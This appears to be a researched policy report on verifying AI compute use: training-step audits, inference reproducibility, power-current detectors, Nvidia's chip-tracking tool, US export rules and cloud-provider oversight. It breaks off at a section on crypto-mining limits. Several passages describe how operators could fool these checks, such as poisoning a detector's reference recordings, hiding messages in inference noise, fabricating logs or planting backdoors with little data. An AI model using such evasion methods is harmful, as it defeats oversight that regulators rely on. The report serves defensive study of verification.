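At each training step, the company computes a digest of that step's record. At regular intervals it also saves everything needed to resume training: the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. When training ends, the company seals the whole series, and any later change to a record would break the seal. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the series is sealed, because a company that knew the choice in advance could perform just those steps honestly. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the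 last state saved before it and repeats the training from there.

The seal fixes the company's claims but does not prove them true, so the auditor has to test them by repeating the work. In separate experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps and matched the original results exactly.

The chance of catching a dishonest company depends on how often it cheats. An auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of finding a false step if there is only one, and about a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating the checks on steps where the company had reported unusual errors or unusual changes to the weights. For two kinds of cheating with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% compared with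 random checks. When the company had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer, because few of the skipped steps looked unusual. The researchers set the number of checks using their knowledge of how the company had cheated, which a real auditor would not have.

Sampling works better against frequent cheating in a large service. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its inference records. A verifier who checks 3,200 records at random has a probability of 1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 96%, of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly affects this figure, so a huge service requires a sample little larger than a modest one does.

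The same random sample of 3,200 steps would probably miss a single bad training step. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could repeat any part of the process. Its training took 80,957 steps, so the sample would include any given step only about 4% of the time, and a developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, with only a few pieces of training data. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to divide up the steps and repeat all of them.

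An exact match shows that the logged code and data produce the logged result, but a developer might have trained the model differently and then constructed a log to fit. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring verifiably random starting weights and a random order of data, and by testing whether the model remembers best the data it supposedly saw last. They acknowledge that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as happens in some reinforcement learning.

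### Why an honest repeat may not match

Re-running is easiest to interpret if the same computation always gives the same answer. On AI chips it often doesn't, because they round after each calculation. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Each entry in the matrix multiplication from the first section is a sum of 1,024 products, and different libraries and chips may add them in different orders. Compilers can also change the result. In an example from Donaghy and colleagues, some compilers turn *a* × *b* + *c* into one instruction that rounds once, while others turn it into two instructions that each round.

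The order of additions can vary even on one machine. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gets identical results every time. But a server groups requests from different users into batches, and batch size affects how the software divides up its sums (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In a Thinking Machines Lab test cited in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 runs of one input through a large open model produced 80 different outputs, although the model always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of one). Even a computation run honestly may therefore fail to match, so simply comparing outputs is not enough to verify it (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026).

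Karvonen and colleagues' solution is to tolerate small differences. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, more than 98% of their tokens match, and the remaining differences follow a pattern that the verifier can learn from honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the promised model from a cheaper version with its weights compressed to four bits each. But Cankaya warns that an operator could hide messages or additional computation among the unexplained differences. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would prevent this, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

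Another solution is to make the software add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that give the same result for any batch size, and the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built them into a faster system. *LLM-42* (2026) instead checks tokens before releasing them to the user, which limits most of the overhead to requests that need repeatable answers. For training, *DASH* (2026) reorganises the backward pass of attention, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, so that a fixed order wastes less time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from the work on inference that exact repeatability is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, but the overhead varies widely.

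| Method | What it makes repeatable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Inference | About 20% of throughput according to Cankaya; 61.5% according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* |
| The same kernels in SGLang | Inference | About 34% |
| Fixed-order attention | Training, in part | Up to 37.9% of throughput; *DASH* makes the backward pass up to 1.28 times faster |
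| Open-1B's software | Training, across several types of hardware | About five times slower than optimised PyTorch |
| Logging the conditions, as Cankaya proposes | Inference on Nvidia GPUs | Negligible |

The 61.5% figure probably measures extra running time rather than lost throughput, which would explain part of the disagreement in the first row.

Open-1B is so slow because Gensyn set a harder goal than most. Many frameworks have a deterministic mode, which makes a program give the same result each time it runs on the same machine with the same software. Gensyn wanted identical results on different machines, so that a volunteer with an Apple laptop could check a step first run on 48 Nvidia H100s. Its software therefore fixes the order of additions, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the sequence of training data on all the hardware it supports. The model has 1.6 billion parameters,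 small by current standards, and Gensyn could train it on only a tenth as much data as a comparable open model. Few developers would voluntarily accept such a slowdown for a frontier model.

Repeatability on one type of hardware is much less demanding, and Google DeepMind has already achieved it at scale. Baker and colleagues note that the company used fully deterministic infrastructure to train the first Gemini models on Google's own chips.

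Cankaya's method leaves the inference software unchanged. The operator records the GPU model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the version of all relevant software, and the batch size at each pass through the model. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, except for some compressed models whose kernels add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the GPU's rounding. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched every value from four types of Nvidia GPU, so a verifier might not need the same hardware as the operator.

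A verifier must know which software versions the operator used and be able to reproduce them, because a change of version can change the results. Moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed values inside one model by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU tested. For the same reason, an operator who secretly altered the software in a way that affected the arithmetic would leave a trace in the results. Because Nvidia's cuBLAS library is closed, Cankaya had to catalogue which kernel it chooses for each size of matrix, and the emulator does not yet cover some proprietary kernels that cuBLAS occasionally uses for short inputs on Hopper GPUs. The study also leaves out training, where the backward pass may add numbers in an unpredictable order unless the developer chooses slower alternatives.

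### Verifying is not preventing

Petrie and Aarne think software of this kind can verify past use but cannot prevent a developer from running something else. Their claim about prevention is well supported. Xia and colleagues' auditor starts after training has finished, and Cankaya's verifier checks answers the model has already given, so neither can stop a forbidden job. Evidence of a secret training run is also much less useful if the developer has already published the model.

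Prevention would require the chip to check for a licence. Like Petrie and Aarne, Baker and colleagues would make each licence renewal depend on evidence of compliance. Baker and colleagues' evidence would be workload certificates. They also suggest a milder version in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one.

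The software can verify only the use that its records cover, so Petrie and Aarne's claim about verification needs a qualification. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining problem into undeclared work in known data centres and undeclared data centres. Re-running a log reveals neither. Complete workload certificates could expose undeclared work in a known data centre if the hardware is secure. To find hidden data centres, a verifier would need other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

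### Measuring the current from outside

A sensor on a GPU's power supply can look for undeclared work without relying on any software the operator controls. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November. Kimpson clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a model, ran it, did other calculations or sat idle.

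Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of the work that an operator might declare: reading prompts, generating text and idling. It then flagged any five-second stretch of current that looked different. Detectors that learn from examples of training can miss disguises that their designers did not anticipate, and this approach avoids that weakness. Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, including alternating it with inference and running both at once. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training.

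On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The detector ran continuously and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches looked wrong. It caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the GPU was idle for nearly all that time and generated text for less than half an hour, so a busy server could have a considerably higher false-alarm rate.

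The method failed when the reference recordings were incomplete or contaminated. Kimpson separates loud failures, which produce obvious false alarms, from silent ones. When he left idling out of the reference altogether, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU sat idle. The silent failures are more dangerous. One occurred when idling appeared only in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, not in those the detector uses to learn what declared work looks like. The threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on declared work.

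An operator could also deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. Adding 18 stretches of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 stretches used to set the threshold completely hid one of the disguised runs. Testing the detector on known training doesn't always expose such tampering. In this case the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have appeared to work. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings and make them over several days, and should test the detector with training that closely resembles declared work. Current measurement methods therefore don't rely on the operator's software, but inspectors need access to the machines to use them.

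Kimpson used a single GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and did not test disguises adapted to the detector. A commercial service runs many models on thousands of chips, and the operator would have to declare every kind of work so that the verifier could record it. The detector also cannot identify the work that triggers an alarm. It signalled an alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU did undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, and it reacted equally to a training run that discarded all its changes to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

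## What does Nvidia already require through its software?

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States must use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool keeps an inventory of a company's GPUs and can show roughly where they are. Nvidia aims to catch smuggling, and the tool does not identify or limit the work a GPU does. But the requirement is a logging rule that a chipmaker imposes through its own software, so it offers some early evidence of how such rules might work.

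### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025, describing it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data-centre operators find overheating or failing GPUs, stay within their power budgets and see how busy their machines were. Nvidia called the service GPU Health on its early-access page.

That month a Reuters report in The Standard, citing people familiar with the matter, said Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said the software might deter smuggling, but that customers could choose not to install it.

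The general release followed in May 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) dates Nvidia's launch post to that month. The tool was free to owners, operators and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

Six months later Nvidia made its GPU tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, as part of a wider overhaul of its export-control compliance. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the next day, and lawmakers wanted answers about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The tool had been available for months, so political pressure probably explains the timing better than any technical advance.

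The requirement names only neoclouds outside the US. Apparently, American cloud companies can still decline the tool, and so can foreign universities, governments and firms that run GPUs for their own use.

### What the tool records

Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program on each host computer, called the agent, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the operator installs the agent and registers it with a token, and the machine appears on a dashboard within about five minutes. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with the driver and CUDA versions. It cannot change settings or stop jobs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code under a permissive licence, so operators can check what it sends. They can also have it write to local files instead of contacting Nvidia.

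Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used similar readings to identify training, so a regulator seeking records of AI training could start from much the same data. However, a dishonest operator could falsify it.

The tool's integrity check, which runs once a day or on request, is harder to fake because it uses attestation.

The software estimates a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the estimate would be about as accurate as those of other internet-based services. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. For a server in Singapore, a reply that fast would rule out Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, but not Malaysia.

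Operators also enter locations themselves, by creating "compute zones" for particular data centres, states or countries and assigning machines to them. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list separate data fields for location and compute zone location. Nvidia did not say in its November announcement which an auditor would rely on. A zone is only the operator's own statement, which an auditor could check against a measured delay.

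Not every GPU supports every function. The table combines the support list Nvidia published at the general release with the plans Reuters reported in December 2025.

| GPU generation | Monitoring | Integrity check by attestation | Location from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Not listed | Not listed | Under study in December 2025 |
| Hopper | Yes | No | Under study in December 2025 |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Planned as the first generation to have it |
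| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Not specified in the 2025 plans |

The lack of signed evidence for Hopper GPUs is an important gap. Hopper includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China. A neocloud with Hopper GPUs could install the tool as required and still get no signed evidence from the tool that the GPUs are the ones the company bought.

In November 2026 Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It gave no total for its data-centre GPUs in use, but that total must be many times larger, since Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. The tool therefore covers perhaps a tenth as many GPUs as may have reached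 China that way. The operators of the covered GPUs also joined while the tool was optional, so they are a poor guide to how operators with something to hide will respond.

### Why a neocloud would comply

If a GPU's owner removes the agent, it can't switch off the GPU. Nvidia didn't specify a penalty or a starting date when it set out the requirement.

A neocloud's main reason to comply is to buy more GPUs. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems and has an office in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence could help his customers get approved for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". The promise is valuable because supply is uncertain now that new US rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Rudometkin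 also worried about the delay for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

After the sale, inspections put pressure on customers to use the tool. Nvidia intends neoclouds to use it to prove the identity and location of their GPUs when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, audits them. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that the GPUs are still there.

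The tool and the visits are more useful together. Suppose a neocloud has bought 1,000 GPUs and only 900 appear in the inventory. The other 100 might be in China, but they might also be spares, under repair or on an isolated network. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal is weak evidence of smuggling, and someone has to visit the site to check. The inventory reduces the number of sites that need a visit. That could help BIS considerably, since the agency is, in CSIS's view, badly short of resources for its task.

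This pressure works best on established companies that expect to buy again. It has little effect on a front company that buys once and disappears, or on someone who already has smuggled chips and never registers them. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The requirement should therefore make it riskier for a legitimate neocloud to divert its GPUs, but it does little to find chips that have already left the legitimate market.

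### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has emphasised that the tool only reads data, partly because China had already accused it of building backdoors into its chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. The US government had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

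The following week, a senior US official said the government was discussing "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to track chips better (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). The remark suggests that existing chips did not yet do what the government wanted, which fits Nvidia's denial, but it also gave Beijing a reason to suspect future chips.

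When Nvidia announced the monitoring service that December, it repeated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Fleet Intelligence fits this statement, because it is software on the host computer and customers can remove it. But the statement covers only what the chips contain now. Nvidia holds the key that signs their firmware, so it could later add a licence check like the one Petrie designed, if the hardware allows it. Publishing the agent's source code doesn't remove this worry, because the firmware remains closed. A Chinese buyer therefore has to trust both Nvidia and the government that regulates it.

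CSIS warns that compulsory controls could drive customers in many countries to other suppliers. It compares them with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s and which would have given the government access to encryption keys. Foreign companies responded by marketing their alternatives as more private. The comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper chip provided secret access to users' data, while Fleet Intelligence reports on machines and its code is public. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify location without making its chips less secure. They may well be right, but buyers who distrust the US government could still avoid the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this would also defeat the US government's aim of making the world rely on American AI infrastructure.

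### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia imposed its requirement voluntarily and could withdraw it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require some form of verification for exported AI chips. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties.

The original bill would have required location verification within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have studied stronger measures, such as tamper resistance or a way to slow a chip down, and could have made them mandatory within two years. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Supporters stressed that the bill covered only chips for AI data centres and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

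The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism can be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic audits at the customer's site also count, so the department could satisfy the law with inspections alone. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the longer deadline and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. A tool like Fleet Intelligence might make surprise visits more useful by helping inspectors choose where to go.

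The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed both versions. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 it described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then Nvidia had privately demonstrated location verification and announced its monitoring service.

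Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had taken a different view in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The account is still plausible, because less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds to use a tool that verifies location.

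The two sides may have meant different things by "feasible". Estimating the location of an honest operator's GPU is fairly easy and cheap. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million, and that the 100 to 500 trusted servers that would measure the delays would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. If a firmware update is enough, the complaint that new chip designs take two to three years is also much weaker.

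Locating a GPU is much harder when its operator wants to deceive the verifier. Critics cited by CSIS doubt that the measurements would withstand a government that controls its own networks, and many data centres restrict or block internet access for security reasons. Nvidia has published nothing that answers the first concern. Even an accurate location reveals little about how a chip is used. In one of the critics' examples, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

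The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers had moved to attach it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text of the defence bill might appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the final text.

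Foster wants to go further. He proposed rules in an earlier interview with Reuters that would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. The bill would limit use rather than require logging, and the host agent could not enforce that limit. Nvidia would probably have to put the licence check in firmware or hardware, and could then no longer tell customers that its GPUs have no kill switch.

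## Does it help when a cloud company runs the chips?

A software rule is easiest to remove when the company it restrains also administers the machine. When an AI developer rents its chips, the cloud company keeps control of part of the machine. The cloud company wants the developer's money, but it has less to gain from a forbidden training run than the developer does, so it may be willing to enforce a rule that the developer would rather remove.

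### What the tenant controls

How much the provider controls depends on what it rents out. In a managed service, the tenant supplies a program and the provider runs it on a system the provider has set up. A tenant can instead rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer. It runs under a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer among several users. The tenant chooses the software inside the virtual machine, usually including the GPU's kernel driver if the provider has assigned it a whole GPU. In a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets a whole physical machine with full administrative access.

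| Layer | Managed service | Virtual machine | Bare-metal rental | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and compiler | Tenant, within the service's limits | Tenant | Tenant | Developer |
| GPU's kernel driver | Provider | Usually the tenant | Tenant | Developer |
| Host system | Provider | Provider | Tenant | Developer |
| Firmware stored in the machine | Provider | Provider | Provider, if it blocks or checks changes | Developer |
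| Network, power and billing | Provider | Provider | Provider | Developer |

The user of a managed service could not avoid a certificate check in the driver, but the tenant of a virtual machine could often install a driver without the check. Because Nvidia's firmware comes with the driver, the tenant may also be able to choose which signed version of the firmware to load. Neither customer can change a rule in the hypervisor.

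A cloud provider can't see most of the software on a machine it rents out as bare metal. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists power consumption and traffic with other machines as measurements a provider can take without privileged access to a machine. The provider also knows which machines it has rented out and for how long, and it can cut them off. A customer with full administrative access can therefore get around most logging rules on the host, but the provider can still enforce a rule about who may rent 10,000 GPUs.

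### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues argue that providers should have legal duties as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. As record keepers, providers would retain information about their customers and how much computing power each uses. As verifiers, they would check customers' statements against that information. As enforcers, they would slow, suspend or refuse service. Heim and colleagues also want providers to protect AI models from theft, which is ordinary security work and doesn't restrict the customer.

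Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. The cloud provider could demand proof of the notification before giving the customer access to the GPUs. If a customer said it was training several small models, the provider could check whether the machines' activity matched that claim and report any mismatch to the regulator.

Providers already have much of the necessary information, because they need it to bill customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them.

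| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably with a loss of speed |
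| Machine measurements | Activity of the GPU's cores and memory | Some do | To some extent, probably with a loss of speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally can't inspect it |

The billing records are the most reliable, since a customer can't use 10,000 GPUs without asking for them. A provider can use these records to estimate the most computation a customer could have performed, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the rental time and the share of top speed that real jobs usually achieve.

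Heim and colleagues applied this to the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the 2023 US executive order on AI. They estimated that a training run of that size would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of top speed. That seems high, because if each chip's top speed is roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough. Either way, very few customers rent on that scale, and the provider could ignore everyone else without examining their work.

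Rules are also easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) points out that a seller has no say in how chips are used after export, while a cloud provider can restrict or end access at any time. Closing an account is routine, but blocking one particular model is much harder because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

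### Can a provider recognise a training run?

A customer with 38,000 H100s might be training one large model, training a hundred smaller ones or running a chatbot. The provider has to look at how the machines behave to tell which. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and having little contact with the outside internet. A provider could set thresholds for these features by hand or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort jobs into categories.

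Researchers have trained classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from individual machines for more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Weiss and others that reached 95% accuracy across ten neural network architectures. Ansari repeats the figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training. But Heim and colleagues' wording could also mean that the classifiers told the ten architectures apart, which would not show that they can distinguish AI training from a weather forecast. Other classifiers have reached similar accuracy on various kinds of high-performance computing, some using only power readings.

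Classifying jobs would probably be harder in a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than those of real customers. They also used few types and sizes of machine, and had no reason to disguise their work. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against jobs designed to look like something else. He also found no published study of how often power readings falsely indicate training.

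Two experiments from 2026 fill only a small part of this gap. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relied on an honest operator, and Kimpson tested disguised training on only one GPU.

Even a classifier that is right 95% of the time would raise mostly false alarms, because nearly all jobs are ordinary ones. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 ordinary jobs and 10 training runs that a law covers, and the classifier gets 5% of each group wrong. It will flag 500 ordinary jobs and nine or ten of the covered runs, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. Heim and colleagues think a 5% error rate may be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

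Billing records can make the problem manageable. If they showed that only 200 of the ordinary jobs used enough chips to be a covered run, the provider could ignore the other 9,800. The classifier would then flag about 10 ordinary jobs and the same nine or ten covered runs, and staff could question all 20 or so customers. There might be more false alarms than this, since large jobs probably resemble frontier training more than small ones do. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which the provider selects customers by their hardware, asks them to declare their work, compares the declarations with the classifier's results and investigates the uncertain cases.

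### Checking who the customer is

Measuring a job is of limited use if the provider doesn't know who is behind it. Heim and Egan proposed that providers verify the identity of every customer above a high threshold of computing use, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Providers already collect names and payment details, but a front company can supply false ones. Heim and colleagues recommend handling such cases with the closer checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company and whoever ultimately owns it. These checks would be impractical to run on every cloud customer but are realistic for the few that can afford a frontier training run.

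The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in early 2024, following the 2023 executive order. Ansari treats the order as evidence that reporting by cloud providers is workable. The evidence is weak, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Ansari acknowledges that nobody had tested whether such reports would be accurate when customers tried to evade them.

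### The US remote-access rules of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

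The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap by controlling the chips inside foreign data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The Bureau will decide each application on its merits.

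If a data centre starts to serve such customers on this scale after the sale, its owner, its operator or another party to the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that already did so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. At 34% of top speed, these would take about 15 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. BIS has therefore set its limit far below the scale of frontier training.

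Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The same rule introduces a licence requirement for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for American-owned companies in those countries if the exporter reports the transactions.

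These checks mainly concern who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would not identify the customer, because an inventory of GPUs doesn't show who is renting them. What the customer does with the chips matters mainly for one exemption, which covers commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies. A provider that relies on this exemption needs some reason to believe that a Chinese retailer, for example, is recommending products rather than training a language model. The provider could accept the customer's word, inspect the work with permission or try to classify it from outside.

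BIS chose a broader restriction than Heim and Egan had recommended. They wanted to deny large amounts of computing power to specific companies on a US blacklist and to monitor other customers. They warned that a blanket restriction on a country would take business from American providers, push customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. The new rule allows licences and exempts smaller amounts of computing power, but it covers Chinese companies even when BIS has no specific concern about them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the rule.

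### Split jobs, confidential work and private data centres

A customer could avoid a threshold by dividing its work among several providers. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank transaction to avoid an automatic report. They want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer that trains a model partly with one provider and partly with another may still show a suspiciously high rate at each. Training with several providers at once is harder because the chips must communicate constantly, but Ansari notes that training this way also makes classifiers less accurate.

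Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The BIS rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network and operate as one system. The rule should cover a single operator's connected sites, but probably not a customer that rents separately from unrelated companies.

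Confidentiality limits what a provider can learn even about a customer it knows well. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data unless they must to keep the machines running or obey the law. Customers can also use a trusted execution environment to hide their work from the provider. Heim and colleagues reject routine access to code and data, and hope that customers will eventually use the same protected hardware to prove selected facts about their work.

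Controls on cloud access can reduce privacy if providers have to send usage data to a government. Heim and Egan argued that the controls need not reduce privacy, because providers already collect this data for billing. But sending it to a government is a new use, and the size and timing of a company's training runs could be valuable to its competitors.

A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it. Ansari calls this one of the main gaps in monitoring based on providers' records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing division, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its work internal. The division would then have to report on its own company. A similar conflict can arise between separate companies, because much frontier development relies on close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's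 with Amazon and Google. A provider that has invested in its customer has a reason to accept a doubtful explanation from it, so a regulator would need to audit the provider as well.

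## What happened when Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining?

Nvidia has built a usage limit into its software before. From February 2021 it sold consumer graphics cards that ran at about half speed when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit involved the driver, the firmware and the chip, and Nvidia said before the launch that users could not remove it. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 they had recovered all of it on most cards.

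Ethereum miners earned money by repeating a calculation, called a hash, on different inputs until one gave a winning result. Graphics cards (GPUs) were good at this work. The faster a card computed hashes, the more it earned, so miners judged cards by their hash rate, in millions of hashes a second (MH/s). When the price of Ethereum soared in the winter of 2020–21, miners competed with gamers for cards that were already scarce.

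### From launch to removal

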